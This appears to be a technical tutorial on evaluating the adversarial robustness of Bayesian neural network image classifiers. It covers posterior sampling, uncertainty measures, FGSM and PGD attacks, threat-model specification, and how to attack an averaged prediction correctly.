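# Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Classifiers

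## Bayesian classifiers and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, so many different networks that fit the training data contribute to each prediction. The spread of their answers is a measure of uncertainty, which a system can use to decide when to decline to answer.

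An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that alterations too small for a person to notice can make even very accurate neural networks fail. Whether Bayesian neural networks are less vulnerable matters because people propose them for settings such as medicine and driving, where a confident mistake can cause serious harm. Evaluating their robustness means measuring how often small alterations change the output, which is easy to do incorrectly.

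### From posterior to prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, the plausibility of each weight setting $w$ before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ measures how well a network with those weights accounts for the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$$

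Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, describe ordinary training, too, as an approximation that replaces the whole posterior with a single spike at its highest point.

To classify an input $x$, a BNN averages the class probabilities of all possible networks, giving each network its posterior weight. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws $S$ weight settings from the posterior and averages over those:

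$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s)$$

Each $w_s$ is a posterior sample, a complete set of weights that defines one network. The average $\bar p$ is the posterior predictive mean, and the model predicts the class with the largest value in $\bar p$. Suppose three sampled networks classify the same blurred photograph.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
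|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sample 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sample 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Posterior predictive mean | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The label is "dog", although two of the three networks would predict "cat" on their own. The model averages probabilities, not votes, so one confident network can outweigh two less confident ones. An attacker may therefore be able to change the model's label without changing the label that any of the networks predicts. For example, if altering the photograph shifts only the third sample, to 0.40 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the mean becomes 0.47 for cat and 0.45 for dog, and the model's label changes to "cat".

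### Where the samples come from

The posterior of a modern network is a distribution over millions of dimensions with many separate peaks, and the methods for sampling from it differ greatly in how much compute they need and how accurately their samples represent it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior density and records its position at intervals. If the simulation runs long enough, the recorded positions follow the exact posterior. This takes an extremely large amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors and report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Even so, other researchers have since questioned whether those runs explored the whole posterior, as Jordahn, Jensen and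 colleagues (2025) note in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*.

Variational inference (VI) replaces sampling with optimisation. It selects the member of a family of simple distributions that is closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The parameter-space version (PSVI) usually gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this doubles the number of parameters to learn. The resulting approximation also typically describes the neighbourhood of only one peak of the posterior.

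Function-space variational inference (FSVI), the method in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), optimises over the functions networks compute, whereas PSVI works with their weights. This is attractive because predictions depend only on the function, and very different weights can produce the same function. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, treat FSVI as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in computer vision.

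Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout (MCD) leaves it on at test time and treats each resulting network as a posterior sample. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) presents MCD as a form of variational inference. MCD scales to large models, but the companion paper *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) acknowledges that its approximation to the posterior is poorly calibrated.

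To build a deep ensemble, one trains several networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, then averages their predicted probabilities. This procedure doesn't explicitly use a posterior, but its prediction formula is the one given above, and Jordahn and colleagues write an ensemble as an approximate posterior with all its mass on a few points. The approximation is surprisingly good. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were.

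According to *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the weakness of an ensemble is that it carries no information about the uncertainty around each of its points. When Jordahn and colleagues added this local information, ensembles of ten or twenty plain networks still predicted better on data resembling the training set, and the enriched ensembles did better only on unfamiliar data. Jain and Bates (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. In their experiments, randomness in training accounted for most of the uncertainty about the model, and ensembles capture that randomness. An ensemble also predicts by averaging, so an evaluator can use whatever attack suits a BNN's averaged prediction.

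### Total uncertainty and its two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. It is zero when one class has probability 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the posterior predictive mean is the total uncertainty of a BNN, and it splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(p_s)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}}\;+\;\underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

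Here $p_s$ is the prediction of sample $s$. Expected data uncertainty is the uncertainty in each network's prediction, averaged over the networks. Smith and Gal illustrate it with a fair coin. No amount of data makes the next toss predictable, so even a perfect model should assign each side a probability of one half. Mutual information, also called epistemic uncertainty, is the part of the uncertainty due to differences between the networks' predictions. It measures how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the true label.

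Two sets of three samples show the difference. Both have the same posterior predictive mean, one third for each class.

| | Predictions (cat, dog, fox) | Total | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) from all three | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Samples disagree | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

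In the upper row, every network is uncertain about the picture. In the lower row, every network is nearly certain, but each predicts a different animal. Total uncertainty does not distinguish these cases, so some detection schemes use mutual information. However, the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the class of models and the input features.

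### The attack as a constrained maximisation

Let $f(x)$ be the class probabilities a model assigns to $x$ (for a BNN, the posterior predictive mean), and let $y$ be the true label. A loss $L$ measures how bad the prediction is. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, which is 0.6 when that probability is 0.55 and 3.0 when it is 0.05. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit:

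$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ caps it. If the model classifies $x$ correctly and $x+\delta$ incorrectly, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial input.

Random testing cannot replace this search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker looks for it deliberately.

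Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so with $m=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ the shift is 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

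$$\tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, in one step. This is exactly the worst perturbation for logistic regression, but only a guess for a network whose loss curves within the permitted region, because it uses only the slope at the starting point.

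Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects the guess as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it:

$$\delta^{(i+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(i)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{(i)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

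Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel's displacement to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. With $\epsilon=0.30$ and $\alpha=0.05$, if a step increases a pixel's displacement from 0.28 to 0.33, the projection reduces it to 0.30. The search can start from the original image or from random points in the region.

The number of steps projected gradient descent needs to fool a classifier varies enormously. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps per image to fool an undefended network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On defended models, some images took thousands of steps.

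### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the radius. Checking every perturbation is computationally out of reach in general, so an evaluator runs an attack and counts the inputs that survive it. The two numbers stand in a fixed relation:

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any particular attack}$$

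Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input. When an attack fails, either no adversarial input exists within the radius or the search missed one. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and FGSM breaks 400 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 55%. If PGD then breaks 900 of the same 950, the figure falls to 5%. The model has not changed, so its true robust accuracy was never above 5%, and the 55% measured under FGSM was correct only as a very loose upper bound.

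Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that *no* attack works. Mądry and colleagues found grounds for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they tested non-Bayesian networks, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

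Other experiments also found that weak attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), PGD and another attack gave upper bounds on robust accuracy that differed by more than 22% for the same MNIST classifier. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the label.

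### Why people expected Bayesian models to resist

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, which for a Bayesian classifier is averaged over sampled networks. If brightening a pixel raises the loss of one network and lowers the loss of another, their gradients partly cancel, so the attacker has a weaker gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues proposed this cancellation as the explanation for the robustness that others had reported, and proved that the average gradient vanishes in an idealised limit.

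The argument depends on the sampled networks having different weaknesses, but early evidence suggested that separately trained networks share them. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an input built to fool one network often fools others, even those with a different architecture or training data. They also tested averaging directly by attacking an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks with FGSM at $\epsilon=0.25$. An attack on the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, slightly higher than the 89.4% they reported for a single network of the same type. When they computed the attack on just one of the twelve, the ensemble's error rate was 87.9%. These results gave little reason to expect that averaging would help BNNs, though they don't rule it out, because twelve networks trained from different seeds are not draws from an exact posterior.

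The other argument concerns uncertainty away from the data. Sampled networks all fit the training images but need not agree elsewhere. If adversarial inputs lie off the surface on which natural images sit, as Smith and Gal hypothesised, the networks should disagree there, mutual information should rise, and the model could reject the input. Gal and Smith proved that an idealised BNN has no adversarial inputs if it is uncertain far from the data and invariant to every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged. They needed the second condition because other researchers had found adversarial inputs in the middle of a data distribution, where a model cannot detect them by their distance from the data.

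Real BNNs satisfy neither condition exactly. Gal and Smith themselves found "holes" in the uncertainty of dropout models, places far from the data where the model was still confident, and designed an attack to search for them. Another problem is that mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty, which, as Smith and Gal noted, falls as a side effect when an attack pushes the probability of a wrong class towards 1. If an attack moves all three networks in the example above to 0.98 for "fox", total uncertainty falls from 1.10 to 0.11 and mutual information falls to zero.

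Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, nevertheless reported that experiments confirmed this expectation, with BNNs achieving both high accuracy and robustness to gradient-based attacks. In 2024, Feng and colleagues challenged this finding, tracing the results to errors in how the attacks were carried out.

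## Defining the prediction rule, the attacker and the perturbation limit

A claim that a BNN is robust is testable only if it states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may alter an input. Security researchers call these statements a threat model. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, keeps their division into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and adds the type of system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens. For a Bayesian classifier, the claim must first state how the system combines posterior samples into a prediction, because different ways of combining the same samples can produce different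 labels.

### The prediction rule

The last layer of a classification network outputs one unbounded score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p(y)=e^{z(y)}/\sum_k e^{z(k)}$. With $S$ posterior samples, a system can choose its label $\hat y$ in at least four ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average the probabilities:}\quad & \hat y=\arg\max_y\ \tfrac1S\textstyle\sum_s p_s(y\mid x)\\
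\text{average the logits:}\quad & \hat y=\arg\max_y\ \tfrac1S\textstyle\sum_s z_s(y\mid x)\\
\text{take a majority vote:}\quad & \hat y=\arg\max_y\ \#\{s:\ \arg\max_k p_s(k\mid x)=y\}\\
\text{use one random sample:}\quad & \hat y=\arg\max_y\ p_s(y\mid x),\quad s\text{ drawn at random}
\end{aligned}$$

Only the average of the probabilities is the posterior predictive mean. The rules can disagree completely, as three sampled networks and one photograph show.

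| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | cat |
| Sample 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | cat |
| Sample 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | dog |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | dog |
| Averaged logits, after softmax | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | fox |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes | cat |
| One random sample | chance 2/3 | chance 1/3 | 0 | cat or dog |

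Averaging logits gives "fox", which none of the networks ranks first. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant that all classes share, so averaging logits ranks the classes in the same order as the geometric mean of their probabilities, as *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows. One value near zero greatly lowers a geometric mean. The probability from sample 3 therefore nearly rules out "cat", those from samples 1 and 2 lower the mean for "dog", and "fox" has the highest mean because every network gives it at least 0.10.

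A verbal description of the prediction rule is not enough, because it can contradict the formula or fit more than one rule. *PEFT for Speech* (2024), a paper on adapting speech models, has a rule headed "Average Output Logits", but the formula averages probabilities. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input, has one version that averages the outputs and another that takes a vote.

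The choice of prediction rule affects accuracy even without an attacker. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging logits was more accurate than averaging the same networks' probabilities at every ensemble size from two to eight. Some researchers also expect logit averaging to help against attacks. *E-SMAD* (2026), an ensemble defence, uses it on the grounds that it preserves the logits' relative sizes and smooths the prediction less. However, *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that majority voting outperforms summed logits. A vote count stays constant until some network changes its label, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack can fail against voting even if the model is no more robust. Neither result is direct evidence about the posterior predictive mean.

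The written rule should also cover preprocessing and any option to reject an input. In Feng and colleagues' selective prediction rule, the system outputs its label if the entropy $H(\bar p)$ is at most a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise rejects the input.

### Stored or fresh posterior samples

An HMC run or a deep ensemble produces a set of weight settings, which a system would normally reuse for every input. Drawing new samples takes little compute with variational inference or dropout, so a system may draw a fresh set for each query. With a stored set, the same input always gets the same label, and an attacker who has the set can optimise against the same networks that will make the prediction. If the system draws a fresh set each time, the attacker computes the perturbation on one set of networks and the system classifies the perturbed input with another.

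Däubener and Fischer worked out what this mismatch is worth. For a linear classifier and a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the attack must travel a distance

$$r=\frac{m}{g\,\cos\alpha}$$

to reach a rival class. Here $m$ is the gap between the scores of the true class and the rival, $g$ is the length of that gap's gradient, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the best direction against the samples that make the prediction. Take $m=0.6$ and $g=0.5$. If the attacker has the exact samples, $\cos\alpha=1$ and a perturbation of length 1.2 is enough. If the direction is off by 53 degrees, $\cos\alpha=0.6$ and the distance grows to 2.0, so a perturbation of length 1.5 that would have succeeded now fails.

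Using more samples to compute the attack reduces the angle, and in their experiments it lowered every model's accuracy under attack. The number of samples used for the prediction hardly mattered. For a variational BNN on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, accuracy under a one-step attack was 35.8% with one prediction sample and 36.5% with a hundred. Their explanation is that extra prediction samples shrink the angle and the gradient together, so $g\cos\alpha$ stays the same on average. An evaluator should therefore state the number of samples for both the attack and the prediction. Feng and colleagues used 10 for each attack step and 100 for the prediction, and found that the attack did not need more.

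Däubener and Fischer conclude that no number of attack samples removes the mismatch completely. This mismatch helps the defender only if the attacker gets just one try. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who resubmits the same input. If a system with fresh randomness classifies an altered image correctly with probability $p$, it is correct on all of $N$ independent tries with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.9$ and 20 tries, that is 12%. A system with fixed randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting gains nothing. They tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The version with fresh noise was less robust to repeated tries than the version with a fixed seed, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies.

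Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against fixed and fresh versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions converged at about five noisy copies, and for a defence built on an energy-based model they were nearly identical. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, showed a larger gap, with 88% accuracy under fresh noise and 67% under one fixed noise pattern. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survives, but 21 points is a large difference. Alternating between three patterns restored the full 88%. An attacker who knows all three patterns has little left to guess, so part of the gap may arise because the attack worked poorly against changing noise. None of the three defences is a BNN, but a dropout network with fresh draws has the same structure.

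The evaluator must separately decide whether the attacker may see the draws. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep something secret if the defender can replace it easily and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each query qualifies if the attacker knows its distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not. By the same standard, stored HMC samples are a poor secret because replacing them after a leak means running the chain again. Public robustness leaderboards avoided the problem by excluding defences that rely on randomness, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

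### The attacker's goal

For a classifier that can refuse to answer, "making it fail" covers at least three different events.

| Goal | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|
| Change the label | the label of $x+\delta$ is wrong |
| Pass a detector | the label of $x+\delta$ is wrong and $H(\bar p)\le\tau$ |
| Get a valid input rejected | $H(\bar p)>\tau$ for $x+\delta$, although $x$ was acceptable |

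Suppose $\tau=0.5$ and the photograph shows a dog. If an attack changes the predicted probabilities to 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the label becomes cat, but the entropy is 0.86 and the system rejects the photograph. If the attack reaches 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy falls to 0.38 and the system accepts the wrong label. An attacker who wants the system to reject valid inputs raises the entropy instead. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes such an attack on a variational BNN. It raised the entropy of ordinary MNIST digits until entropy was almost useless for telling digits from unfamiliar images.

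The threshold also needs a precise definition. If $\tau$ is a fixed number, whether the system rejects an input depends only on that input. If the system instead rejects a fixed share of inputs, an attacker who lowers the uncertainty of some inputs can cause it to reject unaltered ones.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a chosen one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Papers also differ in how they treat inputs that the model already gets wrong. Some require the original to be classified correctly, while others count any change of label as a success, so the same model and attack can produce different figures.

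### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model. For a BNN, this includes the architecture, the posterior or its stored samples, the preprocessing, the prediction rule and any threshold. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole model and can sample from its posterior, and they note that most earlier work on BNNs assumed the same.

A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send inputs and read outputs. Black-box attackers differ in whether they see all the class probabilities or only the label, whether they may send a hundred queries or a million, and whether they have the training data. Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. For instance, an attacker who knows the architecture and training data but not the posterior might train an ordinary network on the same data, then try the inputs that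 fool that network on the BNN. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about models that predict how an environment will change, says that an evaluation with an adaptive attacker should specify the defence's configuration, the model version, the number of queries allowed and what the attacker observes.

White-box access is the right default for measuring robustness. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limit, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a defence which works only in black-box tests may depend on obscurity. The default also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

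A threat model may limit what the attacker knows, but it should not limit the attacker's computing power to a certain number of gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues observe that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

### The perturbation limit

The usual limits on the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10. The limit is higher for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 because people can often still read a digit after a change of 0.3 per pixel, whereas a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

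A perturbation radius can only be interpreted if its norm is known. In a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) evaluates variational BNNs on MNIST under a limit on Euclidean length, so its figures are not directly comparable with results at 0.3 per pixel. The pixel scale also matters, because preprocessing often rescales pixels and a limit of 0.3 after rescaling is different from a limit of 0.3 before it.

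True robust accuracy never rises as the radius grows, because every perturbation within 0.1 is also within 0.3. At a radius of zero it equals ordinary accuracy, so any classifier looks robust if the radius is small enough. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a training penalty to make BNNs robust, claimed its largest benefit on MNIST at a radius of 0.16. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a corrected FGSM attack, the network's accuracy was 24% at 0.16 and 9% at 0.3.

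The standard radii are popular because an ordinary network fails almost completely at them, so a robust model has plenty of room to do better. But if both models score close to zero, the test can't reveal a small difference between them. Feng and colleagues therefore also measured robust accuracy from very small radii up to the standard ones. They varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training epochs, and plotted the best and worst results for each kind of network. At small radii, the random seed and these settings changed robust accuracy substantially, and BNNs had no marked advantage over deterministic networks. At the standard radius, the settings made almost no difference because every model failed. Comparing one BNN with one ordinary network at a small radius may therefore show little more than the effect of tuning. It is much safer to plot robust accuracy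 across the whole range of radii, with several training runs for each kind of model.

Real attackers need not respect any such limit. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within a norm limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. This narrower condition is useful because everyone can agree on what counts as a violation. They add that even this well-defined problem remains largely unsolved.

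### The deterministic baseline

The claim that BNNs are *inherently* robust is a comparison, so a BNN's accuracy under attack should be judged against that of a deterministic network. In MNIST tests by Feng and colleagues, a convolutional network trained with FSVI kept 42% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 37% for a deterministic network of the same architecture and 21% for the HMC version. Under PGD, the figures were 0.6% for both FSVI and HMC and 1.1% for the deterministic network.

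A BNN and the deterministic network it is compared with need the same architecture, because architecture can affect robustness more than the method of inference does. When Feng and colleagues replaced the small convolutional network with ResNet-18, a deeper standard design, the accuracy of FSVI under FGSM on MNIST fell from 42% to 6%. If they had compared a small BNN with a deterministic ResNet, they could have mistaken the effect of the architecture for a benefit of Bayesian inference.

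Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs, also has to match, because a model can gain robustness by fitting the data badly. Feng and colleagues cite work by Blaas and Roberts on variational BNNs, in which a narrow prior made the output less sensitive to the input but left the network unable to fit the data, while a wide prior let the network fit the data but made its output more sensitive. Comparing such a BNN with a more accurate ordinary network would measure this trade-off. The baseline should also get as much tuning as the BNN, since weight decay in ordinary training plays much the same role as a prior.

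The baseline is also a check on the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defence. If an ordinary network stays accurate at a radius where such networks are known to fail, the attack is probably faulty.

### A specification for one model

The specification below is for a dropout network that Feng and colleagues tested on MNIST. The model, sample counts, main radius and baseline are theirs. The other entries are illustrative, and another evaluator could choose differently. The specification does not name an attack, because the attacker may use any method. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case, which can help evaluators choose one.

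| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then fully connected layers with 256 and 10 units; dropout rate 0.1 after each activation |
| Preprocessing | Pixels scaled to the range 0 to 1, nothing else |
| Prediction rule | Average the softmax probabilities of 100 posterior samples; output the class with the largest average |
| Rejection | None; every input receives a label |
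| Posterior samples | Fresh for each query; the attacker can draw others from the same distribution (10 per attack step) but cannot see or repeat those used for the prediction |
| Submissions | One per altered image |
| Goal | Any wrong label; images misclassified before the attack count as errors |
| Access | White-box: architecture, weights, dropout rate, preprocessing and prediction rule; no limit on computation |
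| Perturbation limit | At most 0.3 per pixel, with the altered image kept between 0 and 1; repeat at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Baseline | Deterministic network of the same architecture; clean accuracy 99.34%, against 99.39% for the dropout network |
| Training runs | Five seeds for each kind of network |

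## Attacking the averaged prediction

A deterministic network gives FGSM or PGD one gradient to follow for each input, but a BNN has a gradient for every posterior sample, and how an attacker should combine them depends on the prediction rule. If the BNN predicts with the posterior predictive mean, the attack has to lower the average probability of the true class. An attack that combines the gradients differently can fail on images where a correct attack would succeed.

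### Loss of the average and average loss

Let $p_s$ be the probability that posterior sample $s$ assigns to the true class, and $\bar p$ the mean of these probabilities over $S$ samples. Cross-entropy gives two natural losses for the whole set:

$$\underbrace{L(\bar p)=-\ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s}p_s\Big)}_{\text{loss of the average}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\bar L=\frac1S\sum_{s}\big(-\ln p_s\big)}_{\text{average loss}}$$

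The formulas differ only in whether one averages before or after taking the logarithm. To compare the gradients, note that $\nabla p_s=p_s\nabla\ln p_s$. Differentiating each loss with respect to the input then gives

$$\nabla_x L(\bar p)=-\sum_s\frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\,\nabla_x\ln p_s\qquad\qquad\nabla_x\bar L=-\sum_s\frac1S\,\nabla_x\ln p_s$$

The average loss weights all sampled networks equally, whereas the loss of the average weights each network by its share of the total probability on the true class. Almost all the weight therefore goes to networks that still classify the image correctly. This matches the prediction rule, which averages the networks' probabilities. If one of three networks gives the true class a probability of 0.01, driving that probability to zero lowers the mean by only 0.0033.

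Suppose a two-class model averages three sampled networks, which give the true class probabilities $p_s$ of $0.9$, $0.9$ and $0.01$. The mean is 0.603, so the averaged prediction is still right, although the third network is wrong. The slope of $\ln p_s$ with respect to the true class's logit is $1-p_s$. Multiplying this slope by the weight a loss gives each network yields the size of that loss's gradient with respect to the network's logit.

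| | $p_s$ | Slope $1-p_s$ | Share of the push, average loss | Share of the push, loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8% | 47% |
| Sample 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8% | 47% |
| Sample 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 83% | 5% |

About 83% of the average loss's gradient comes from the network that is already wrong, because $-\ln p$ keeps growing as $p$ approaches zero.

This can reverse the direction of a step. For example, brightening a pixel might lower the true-class logit in samples 1 and 2 and raise it by the same amount in sample 3. For the average loss, the three slopes sum to $0.10+0.10-0.99=-0.79$, so the attack darkens the pixel and makes samples 1 and 2 more confident in the true class. For the loss of the average, the weighted slopes sum to a positive number, so the attack brightens the pixel. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so an attack on the average loss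 takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

The two losses can also rank finished perturbations differently. Suppose perturbation A lowers sample 3's true-class logit by 3, and perturbation B lowers those of samples 1 and 2 by 1.2 each.

| | True-class probabilities | Mean | Average loss | Loss of the average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90, 0.90, 0.01 | 0.603 | 1.61 | 0.51 | right |
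| Perturbation A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.0005 | 0.600 | 2.60 | 0.51 | right |
| Perturbation B | 0.73, 0.73, 0.01 | 0.490 | 1.74 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker can change the label by maximising the loss of the averaged prediction, which favours B. Maximising the average loss instead favours A, which leaves the label unchanged.

The correct gradient depends on the system's prediction rule. If the system averages logits, the attacker should average them before computing the loss. Under this rule, these three networks would misclassify the original image even without an attack, since the averaged logits correspond to a probability of 0.48 for the true class. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* also covers attacks on the entire posterior predictive distribution, which require their own objective and gradient estimate.

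### Two meanings of expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), the general method for attacking randomised systems, in 2018. The attacker optimises an expectation over the system's randomness instead of the output of a single run. Researchers take this expectation over different quantities. Feng and colleagues use EOT to mean the loss of the average prediction, and they point out that some other researchers take the expectation of the gradients. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) do so in *DRIFT*, a defence that passes each image through a randomly selected filter, as do Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) in *DIGN*, a defence that adds random noise to each image. Both papers estimate the gradient of the average loss.

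That choice is less of a problem for these two defences than for a BNN, because each of their predictions uses a single random draw rather than an average. For a BNN that averages its samples, "PGD with EOT" could mean either attack, so an evaluator should give the formula.

### What Jensen's inequality implies

Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function, such as $-\ln$, the value at an average never exceeds the average of the values. Hence, for every input,

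$$L(\bar p)\;\le\;\bar L$$

with equality only when all samples give the true class the same probability. On this basis, Feng and colleagues call an attack on the average loss weaker whenever the loss is convex, and they recommend attacking the loss of the average.

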